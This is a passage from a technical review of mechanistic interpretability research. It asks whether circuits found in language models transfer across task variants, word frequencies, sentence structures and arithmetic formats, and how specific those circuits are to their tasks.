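where f is the faithfulness score. In words, it is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the circuit found on that variant. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the variation that comes from redrawing the test prompts at random, typically about 0.06. Excluding one pair whose scores were too unstable, this gave 136 pairs across the three models.

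| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. But entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, because it has eight variants for the object's position and seven for the list's length, and every pair within each set counts. Without entity binding, the totals are 15, 16 and 4. The overall proportions therefore depend heavily on which variants the researchers chose to write.

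The largest failures come from changing which position the prompt asks about. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on prompts that ask for the eighth of eight objects scores 0.93 on those prompts, while the circuit found on prompts that ask for the first object scores only 0.27 on them. The eighth-position circuit scores 1.22 on first-position prompts. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80.)

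The seven pairs that transfer neither way are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, come from replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The failure is clearest in GPT-2. On letters, the circuit for names scores 0.56 and the circuit for letters scores 0.83. On names, the circuit for letters scores 0.60 and the circuit for names scores 0.73. Three other pairs involve the eighth position in entity binding, and the last compares three-person prompts with prompts that contain an extra sentence. Some pairs are less convincing than others. On prompts about the fourth object, for example, Qwen's eighth-position circuit still scores 0.92, only just far enough below 0.98 to count as a failure.

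Rai and colleagues also compared the circuits' edges, measuring overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 71 have an index of 71/129, or 0.55. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of 0.026, while circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts have an overlap of 0.58. One-way and two-way pairs are both close to 0.58, so one can hardly tell from the edges alone whether a circuit transfers. The exception is position, where overlap in Qwen is between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and falls steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

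### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, the mechanism behind the wider circuit may include the narrower one, or the two mechanisms may be different and partly overlap. In the first case, a circuit for long lists of boxes might contain everything needed for short ones. But every circuit contains 5% of the edges, so neither circuit can contain the other unless they are identical. At most, one could include all the edges that matter in the other.

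One-way transfer can also arise when one of the searches went badly. In GPT-2, the circuit found on passive prompts scores 0.52 on those prompts, while the circuit found on BABA prompts (which begin "When John and Mary") scores 0.85 on them. Evidently a much better circuit of the same size existed for the passive prompts, and the search missed it. When a circuit that scores 0.52 on its own prompts does badly on others, that is only weak evidence that the model uses a different mechanism there.

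The definition of failure also contributes, because it counts only scores that are too low. On lists of two boxes, Qwen's circuit for lists of eight scores 1.98, so it shifts the output nearly twice as far as the full model does. This counts as a successful transfer because the circuit found on lists of two scores only 1.11. If failure were instead measured by distance from the full model's score of 1, the eight-box circuit would be off by 0.98 and the two-box circuit by 0.11. The definition also counts very small shortfalls. Both one-way results in arithmetic rest on shortfalls of about 0.03, which may be statistically detectable but are weak evidence of a different mechanism.

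Direct ablation on the indirect-object task gives a cleaner example. In GPT-2, the circuit for BABA prompts scores 0.94 on BABA and 0.93 on ABBA, while the circuit for ABBA prompts scores 0.87 on ABBA and only 0.54 on BABA. Franco and colleagues had found that the two orders use heads in different ways. Both results can be true because a circuit of more than 1,600 edges can contain the edges needed for both orders, even if the search that found it used prompts in only one order.

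### Grouping the prompts first

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to divide the prompts into groups before averaging anything. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution scores of all edges on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total size of the scores. Each prompt becomes a list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
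4. Group prompts that are close together, using a standard method called k-means clustering.
5. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

The last step uses an existing search method unchanged. Franco and colleagues handle averaging differently. They represent each group with the traced circuit that has the smallest average distance from the others, so the representative always comes from an actual prompt.

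The method separates whole tasks very well. Rai and colleagues gave it about 1,000 unlabeled prompts from several tasks, and in all three models every group contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2, it produced three groups of sequence prompts and four of indirect-object prompts. The sequence circuits were highly faithful on new sequence prompts and scored near zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and vice versa. As a control, the researchers randomly divided the same prompts into groups of the same sizes. The circuits from these groups worked about equally well on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

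The results are weaker within a task. A standard rule for choosing the number of groups, which compares how tight they are with groups in random data, typically gave ten when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of groups by hand to match the number of variants, which requires already knowing how many kinds of prompt the dataset contains.

Even with that help, the method is reliable only for the clearest differences. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transfers, it put the two variants mostly into different groups. The groups' circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. In entity binding, the method isolated prompts about the first and eighth objects but mixed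 prompts about the positions in between.

It can also separate prompts whose circuits are nearly interchangeable. In Llama, "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" always fell into different groups. Yet the circuit for sums in symbols scores 1.00 on sums in words, and the circuit for sums in words scores 0.90 on sums in symbols. The groups may reflect how the model processes the question, while the addition itself stays the same. This example supports Rai and colleagues' caution in calling their groups hypotheses about mechanisms.

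### Noise and rephrasing

Circuits can also differ because the search is noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with another sample. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they ablated each edge on each prompt to get exact scores. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

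A wide spread doesn't by itself make the averages unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the average and there are 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1/√1,000 of the average, or about 3%. But a circuit depends on how edges rank, and if many edges near the cut-off have similar averages, a 3% error can change which ones are included. A wide spread can also come from several mechanisms. Edge p in the earlier example has an average and a standard deviation of 0.5 without any noise.

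Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets from each original one, picking prompts at random with repetition, and searched for a circuit again on each. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the search settings could alter the circuit even more. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, one scoring method gave an indirect-object circuit of nine edges, only one of which was in the typical six-edge circuit. However, all the circuits in that comparison gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that explain so little can be expected to disagree with each other, so the comparison is little evidence about how stable faithful circuits are.

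Better scoring can remove some of this noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input in small steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original, but it weights the gradients differently:

EAP-IG score = (total change in the activation) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = sum over all steps of (gradient × change in the activation during that step)

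Suppose the activation rises in two steps, from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.0, and the metric rises by 2 per unit of activation in the first step but doesn't change in the second. The true effect is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.0 by the average gradient of 1.0 and gives 1.0. It would therefore rank this edge below one with a steady effect of 1.5, although ablating this edge changes the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate contributions, CEAP always ranks them by the effect of ablating them, while EAP-IG may not. They tested both methods by comparing the circuits each one found from four samples of 1,000 prompts each. In four models, the CEAP circuits often overlapped more than the EAP-IG circuits, and otherwise about as much, and they were no less faithful.

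Rephrasing is harder to deal with, because the differences it causes aren't estimation errors. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group had much in common. Using more prompts or better scores would only measure this difference more precisely. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in the indirect-object task and in Pythia-160M.

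They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can express a task in an unlimited number of ways. This matters for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by changing a circuit. In one of their examples, the same intervention on a circuit encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and singular verbs on another. Training models with mostly zero weights did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

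Méloux and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that rewording has a small effect. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, well above the 0.56 for resampling. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports small effects of rewording, for prompts that ask a model to rate something, such as how grammatical a sentence is. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits from before and after the instruction was reworded overlapped by 75%, compared with 65–70% for circuits from two halves of the same data. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields as well gave edge overlaps of only 39–56% in one set of results, depending on the size of the circuit.

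Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts as rephrasing. Turning "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" into "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5" keeps the structure of the problem the same. Wu and colleagues' agreement templates often change it. After "The author from the towns", the verb has to agree with the first noun, while after "The authors that the guard" it has to agree with the last one. Finding a different circuit for each would show that the dataset puts two grammatical problems under one name, not that the model is sensitive to mere wording. This explanation is tentative because the studies also use different models and search methods, but it suggests that circuits carry over to some paraphrases better than others.

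Wu and colleagues think a third kind of variation, in faithfulness from one prompt to the next, is mostly harmless. Like Miller and colleagues, they found prompts with extreme scores. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the full model's behaviour by 27%, but larger circuits missed it by up to about 8,000%. The worst scores tend to come from prompts where the full model responds almost identically to the original and the counterfactual, so even a small gap between the circuit and the model becomes a large percentage.

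### Defining a task by its circuit

Rai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's computation, rather than a human description, should determine the boundaries of a task. Rai and colleagues want circuits for mechanisms instead of tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of samples that use the same circuit. What counts as one task would then depend on the model. ABBA and BABA prompts might be two tasks for GPT-2 small but one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where they fall into the same group and the circuit for each type of prompt works almost as well on the other.

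Researchers can define a task by its circuit if they start from single prompts. A circuit search doesn't need a whole dataset, so they can find a circuit for each prompt, compare the circuits, and only then call a group of prompts a task. Without that starting point, the definition would be circular, because researchers normally define a task circuit as the part of the model that performs the task.

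Human judgement still enters earlier, because each search in these two studies needs a counterfactual prompt and a metric, and the researcher chooses both with a task in mind. Someone who pairs "The keys on the table" with "The key on the table" and compares "are" with "is" has already decided to study agreement. The resulting circuits may divide agreement into several tasks, but they can't reveal anything the model does with these prompts that is unrelated to number.

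It is also unclear what counts as "the same circuit". Llama's circuits for sums in symbols and sums in words have an overlap of only 0.35, lower than six of the seven pairs that do not transfer in either direction, yet each circuit performs the other's task almost perfectly. Whether they count as one task or two therefore depends on whether we compare their edges or their behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly warns that a circuit may not uniquely identify the underlying mechanism. Because different edges may carry out the same algorithm, this also weakens Wu and colleagues' argument that models with a different circuit for each template use redundant algorithms and so compress their knowledge poorly.

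A single measure of whether prompts use the same circuit can still fail to divide them into separate tasks, because it has to meet two conditions. If A uses the same circuit as B, then B must use the same circuit as A. If A uses the same circuit as B, and B the same circuit as C, then A must use the same circuit as C. Transfer often fails the first condition, since 86 of the 136 pairs transfer only one way. Overlap fails the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, every pair of neighbouring positions in Qwen's entity binding uses the same circuit, but the first and eighth positions don't. A researcher could still cut such a continuum into groups, but the number of tasks would depend on where they made the cuts.

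More seriously, the definition can protect a circuit from counterevidence. If the circuit fails on a new prompt, one can say that the prompt belongs to another task, so no result could disprove the claim that the circuit performs its task. Physicians similarly began to define some diseases by their cause instead of their symptoms, but they could look for a bacterium without first deciding which patients had the disease. An equivalent here would be a rule that assigns a new prompt to a task from its text alone, before anyone runs a circuit on it. If the circuit then wasn't faithful on that prompt, the failure would count against it.

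Rai and colleagues partly address this by testing each group's circuit on prompts not used to find it. But they leave open how to assign new prompts to groups, and what to do with groups that nobody can describe. Wu and colleagues likewise say there is no principled way yet to tell which templates engage the same circuit. Applying the definition to everything a model does would be harder still, because a line of poetry, unlike an agreement prompt, has no obvious counterfactual.

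## Circuits that carry over to new data: copying, agreement and arithmetic

When a circuit fails on a variant of its task, the model may be using another mechanism, the search may have found a poor circuit, or the variant may require something different. Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs of variants mix all three explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* rules out the third by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words in the prompts are, and its circuits carry over well. Two other studies, one of subject-verb agreement and one of arithmetic, change more about the prompts and get more mixed results.

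### Copying rare and common words

In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The correct next word is the sixth word. Grammar and meaning don't help, so the model has to copy. In the counterfactual prompts, other random words replace the repeated five, so there is nothing to copy.

The researchers used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text. Within each band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, and either property could have affected the circuits, so every band has 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition, the control, draws from all four bands in proportion to the words'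 frequency.

The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest copies correctly only 30% of the time in the rarest band and 67% in the most common, so its circuits are weaker evidence.

The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, a search that goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if ablating it changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold. They used three separate samples of prompts for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the band where the search found it.

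Word frequency has a real but very small effect on which edges the search selects. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands have an average overlap of 0.37, and two from the same band have an overlap of only 0.39. The difference is at most about 0.03 in the other models too. Most of the variation between circuits comes from drawing a new sample of prompts, and this variation hardly affects performance. A circuit found on one sample is about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own.

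The circuits also work on other bands. In the four larger models, their average accuracy on the other conditions is only two or three percentage points below their accuracy on their own. This average hides an asymmetry, which appears when the two rarer bands and the two more common ones are pooled:

| Model | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 43.1% | 29.3% |
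| Pythia-160M | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 92.1% | 71.7% |

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the rarest band contain 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band, so the larger circuits include more of what the smaller ones need. They found further support for this explanation when they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement with rarer and more common nouns. The rare-noun circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

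### What the differing edges do

Circuits could transfer well on average and still contain some edges that help only with rare words. To check, the researchers sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. They took the edges found in all five conditions as a core, added the edges specific to one condition, and compared the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition)

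A value of 100% means the edges help as much on the other conditions as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 0.756 on the edges' own condition and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest value was 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

These gains are surprisingly large for edges that occur in only one condition. In every model, the gain on the edges' own condition equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. Yet *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports that edges found in a single condition contribute almost nothing to closing this gap. The most likely explanation is that the test added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including those it shares with some of the other conditions. If so, the 81–97% shows how well whole circuits transfer, not that edges unique to one band are useful in all of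 them.

The evidence for a shared mechanism doesn't depend on this figure. The core alone keeps 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-160M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. But adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in all models above 70 million parameters. One set of edges is therefore enough for both rare and common words.

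### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The core of Pythia-1.4B would have looked nearly complete under source-level evaluation, which is more permissive than edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains at least one of them, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected.

Suppose head P sends information about the previous word to three later heads, X, Y and Z. The model copies correctly if at least two of them receive it. The circuit for rare words keeps the edges P→X and P→Y, while the circuit for common words keeps P→X and P→Z. Both circuits also contain the edges from X, Y and Z to the output.

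| Edges kept from P | Edge-level result | Source-level result |
|---|---|---|
| P→X, P→Y (rare words) | 2 heads informed, correct | 3 heads informed, correct |
| P→X, P→Z (common words) | 2 heads informed, correct | 3 heads informed, correct |
| P→X (in both circuits) | 1 head informed, wrong | 3 heads informed, correct |

At the source level, all three rows are the same test, because P's output always reaches X, Y and Z. The rare-word circuit would pass on common words even if P→Y were useless there, since the test also restores P→Z. At the edge level, the test restores only the circuit's own edges, so passing on common words is evidence that those edges are enough. A core can also fail when neither circuit is specialised, as in the last row, where the search had two equally good edges and happened to pick a different one each time.

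In the five Pythia models, the core's accuracy ranges from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The gap between the two levels grows from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. For the indirect-object circuit, however, Miller and colleagues found that the source-level test gave the lower score. They used the logit difference, which extra edges can lower if they work against the right answer.

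### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

To check that the method could also detect when a model uses two different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model must copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a fixed table memorised during training. In six of these models, a separate ablation test confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the lookup on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of about −6%.

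The method can therefore distinguish a mechanism that uses heads from one that uses MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to separate. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so a circuit could seem to transfer even if the two bands used the same edge at different positions.

In another test, the researchers took the model's vector at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the swap worked best late in the network, and in three of the five models it worked best in the last layer. By then the vector may simply encode the answer, however the model computed it.

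Transfer efficiency also depends on the type of ablation. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 97% to 66% when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of counterfactual values. However, the gains were much smaller with averages, and the advantage on a circuit's own band was not statistically significant.

### An agreement circuit and the adverb that defeats it

The prompts in the copying study all have the same structure, but Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested a circuit on sentences with different structures. They found it in Pythia-1B with prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", after which the verb should be singular even though the nearest noun is plural. The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are active at the subject, "guard", and most of them respond more strongly to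 plural nouns than any other neuron in their layer. The head moves information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

Yao and colleagues didn't use the usual faithfulness score, which requires ablating everything outside the circuit. They measured how well the circuit controls the verb while the rest of the model stays intact. To do this, they ran the model on "The guard near the doctors" but gave the circuit the activations it has on "The guards near the doctors":

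sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_plural)

Here G is the log-probability of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb on the singular prompt, G_swap is the same difference after the swap, and G_plural is the difference on the plural prompt. Their averages were 3.48, −2.29 and −3.48. The swap moved the output by 5.77, which is 83% of the 6.96 gap between G and G_plural. When Yao and colleagues instead replaced the circuit's activations with averages, the model's preference for the right verb fell by 78%.

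They then tested the same 18 neurons and head on other prompts:

| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| No other noun | The guard | 78% |
| 80 examples from Wikipedia text | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
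| 13 new subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verbs | The guard near the doctors (runs/run) | 85% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Introductory phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The results for new words are good evidence that the circuit isn't limited to the 16 subjects and six verb forms used to find it. The Wikipedia examples add less evidence than one might expect from natural text, because most of them have the same structure as the examples used to find the circuit, a noun followed by a prepositional phrase, as in "The walls of the nave".

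The circuit fails most clearly when the sentence includes an adverb. The model itself handles "The guard near the doctors often" correctly, with a slightly stronger preference for the singular verb (3.70) than without the adverb. But after the swap, it still prefers the singular verb by 0.56, whereas a working circuit would have made it prefer the plural. The model must therefore be handling much of this agreement outside the circuit.

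Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end of the circuit may work only directly after a noun phrase. The neurons may depend on the whole subject phrase having just ended, in which case they wouldn't work after an adverb that separates the subject from the verb. They can't depend on the last word being a noun, because the circuit also works after "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. Yao and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the first part of the circuit and searching for other neurons at the adverb. If the search succeeds, most of the circuit would carry over and only its last step would change.

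In all of Yao's templates, the verb belongs to the main clause and agrees with the main subject, even across a relative clause. Wu and colleagues' templates differ in whether the verb agrees with the first noun or the last. The good transfer in Yao's results therefore need not conflict with Wu's finding that agreement templates in GPT-2 small fall into two groups whose circuits share almost no edges. Yao's results show that a circuit can work for many sentences that pose the same grammatical problem, but leave open whether it works when the verb agrees with the last noun instead.

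The circuit also depends on judgement. The researchers added some neurons by hand to those with high attribution scores, then removed three of the 21 candidates because they made little difference. They don't consider the circuit complete, as a second head also carries some number information. The same circuit also might not work in an earlier version of the model. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gets 99% of its agreement pairs right, but it relies mainly on two heads in the last layer. By step 18,000, the head in the final circuit has become the most important one. None of ten training runs of Pythia-410M had the same top three heads after 2,000 steps as at the end.

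### Arithmetic in numerals and in words

These models do copying and agreement tasks well in nearly every version tested, but in arithmetic, a model that solves "44 + 22 =" may fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal workings predict such failures. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The problems use only addition and subtraction, with two or three numbers of two or three digits each.

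For each format, they calculated attribution scores for the MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, using a counterfactual that swaps plus and minus signs. They based the scores on the answers the model actually gave. In formats where the model is usually wrong, using the correct answers would have identified the neurons that should produce the answer instead of those that do. They called the top-scoring 1% of neurons the circuit. The term is looser here than in the other two studies, because the set contains no attention heads or edges and nobody tested whether it can do arithmetic on its own.

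| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so all three figures are well above chance. But even for English, only about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other. The overlap follows the order of difficulty in every model.

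Overlap also predicts which models generalise better. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's overlap and its accuracy is 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result is not statistically significant. With so few models, the correlations can't separate the effect of overlap from that of general ability. A stronger model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

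Comparing problems within the same model avoids this difficulty. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the numeral circuit's neurons. Models answered correctly more often when this total score was higher, with a significant correlation in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations were between 0.29 and 0.38. Accuracy was near zero when the total score was low, but models often still failed when it was high, because using these neurons doesn't guarantee that every other step works.

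Failure is also easier to predict here because the median model fails on 93% of the Italian problems, so always predicting failure would be right that often. The circuit's ability to separate right from wrong answers within a format is more informative.

To check that the neurons have a causal role, the researchers set them to their activations from the original problem while the model read the version with swapped signs. The more this moved the output back towards the original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the original problem. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was much stronger than for random neurons.

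A simpler measure predicts correctness as well as the circuit does, or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit with answer entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit in English (11.9% against 11.0%), but much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The circuit still added some information beyond entropy in all three languages. It also matched or beat classifiers trained on numeral problems to predict correctness, without needing any correct answers itself.

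How well the circuit predicted success depended on the problems used to find it. A circuit based on numeral problems that Llama had solved predicted success in all three languages, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. One based on problems it had got wrong had correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. When the researchers selected problems so that Llama got 80% right in every format, the circuit from each format, not just numerals, predicted success in all the others. They take this as a sign of a shared arithmetic circuit that each format uses to a different degree, though they haven't worked out what the shared neurons compute.

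### The failures that remain

In the copying study, two samples of the same prompts gave quite different circuits, so the different edges in Rai and colleagues' results are poor evidence of different mechanisms. But seven of Rai and colleagues' pairs transfer in neither direction. These are failures of performance, so the copying results don't justify dismissing them as differences in edges alone.

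The two studies may differ more in how they describe the one-way failures than in what they found. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits average 88% accuracy on their own condition, while common-word circuits reach only 72% on rare words. Rai and colleagues would probably have counted such a drop as a failed transfer, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes it to circuit size. If that is right, some of Rai's one-way failures might disappear with larger circuits.

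The three studies also suggest which changes a circuit is likely to still work after. Replacing words had little effect in copying and agreement, while an adverb in front of the verb halved the agreement circuit's sufficiency. Writing numbers as words changed most of the neurons in the arithmetic circuit and greatly reduced the models' accuracy. Rai's variants often changed which item the model had to retrieve or how many it had to track, so it isn't surprising that they caused more failures than a change in word frequency.

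Even so, nobody could have inferred the adverb's effect from the agreement circuit's success on adjectives, relative clauses and new verbs. Yao and colleagues found it because they happened to test adverbs. Each of the three studies tests variations that its researchers chose, and good results on those don't establish how likely a circuit is to fail on others. The studies also test each circuit only on its own task. The ten neurons that respond to plural subjects, for example, might also help the model choose between "it" and "they", and none of these agreement tests would reveal that.

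## Removing one task's circuit and testing the other tasks

Researchers can check whether a circuit is specific to one task by removing it and testing the model on other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with six tasks in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect-object task, questions about the colours of objects in a short passage, and two sets of science exam questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The colour and science questions are multiple choice, so the model answers with a letter.

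### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani looked for circuits at two levels of detail. Component circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these. Neuron circuits consist of single MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208. They chose neurons because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neuron circuits as small and as faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough.

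For each task, Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consists of the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They scored the units with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP is a variant of the simple attribution score that computes the gradient as if the attention weights, the normalisation and the slope of each neuron's response were constants.

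Their measure of consistency is reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and the task's circuit contains 18 of them, reuse on that prompt is 75%. They then set the task's circuit to zero, ran the model on 200 new prompts, and calculated

necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

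The random parts come from outside the circuit and should match it in number and type. This control is needed because removing any large part of a model does some damage. But a circuit can pass this test without being specific, since a part that every task needs is also necessary for this one. The specificity gap addresses this:

specificity gap = (drop on task A without A's circuit) − (average drop on task A without another task's circuit)

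Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right, and 20% after losing the addition circuit, a drop of 70 points. If removing each of the other five circuits separately leaves its accuracy on addition at 80%, 70%, 75%, 85% and 65%, the average drop is 15 points, and the gap between the two drops is 55 points. If those removals also left its accuracy at 20% on average, the gap would be zero.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
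|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Removing another task's component circuit harms a task about as much as removing its own, even though component circuits are consistent from prompt to prompt. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than other tasks, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt. The pattern is the same when activations are replaced with averages instead of zeros. In that test, the gaps between the effects of removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's are 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

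### What the size of the units explains

The result for components is partly due to how few components there are. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks in nearly all the top places, perhaps because each contains more than 9,000 neurons. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so circuits made up only of MLP blocks would overlap by at least 0.85 whatever the tasks were. Removing such a circuit removes almost every MLP block in the model, which would probably ruin performance on any task. The absence of a gap in the Gemma models is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use the same mechanism.

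The random control has a related problem, which is that the circuit leaves too few MLP blocks to match it. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 MLP blocks, leaving only two for a control that should also have 24. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit contains all 28, leaving none. So the necessity measured for component circuits under EAP-IG partly reflects the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing other components.

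The other three models give better evidence. Their EAP-IG circuits are mostly attention heads and have less in common, but the average gaps are still only −0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points. Under RelP, the gap is about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. So component circuits can be somewhat specific to a task, and in Gemma 2 2B their gap under RelP (13.1 points) is fairly close to that of the neuron circuits (17.9). However, the neuron circuits have the larger gap in all five models under both methods.

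### What low reuse leaves out

Reuse of 3.9% is low but above chance, and the few neurons that recur matter a great deal. If the top 10% were random, practically no neuron would appear on half of the prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has only about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average more than 2,500. Removing a multiple-choice task's own neuron circuit reduces the model's accuracy on that task by 55–72%, about the drop expected if the model could only guess among four letters. Removing another task's circuit reduces accuracy by 26–31%, so neuron circuits aren't cleanly separate either.

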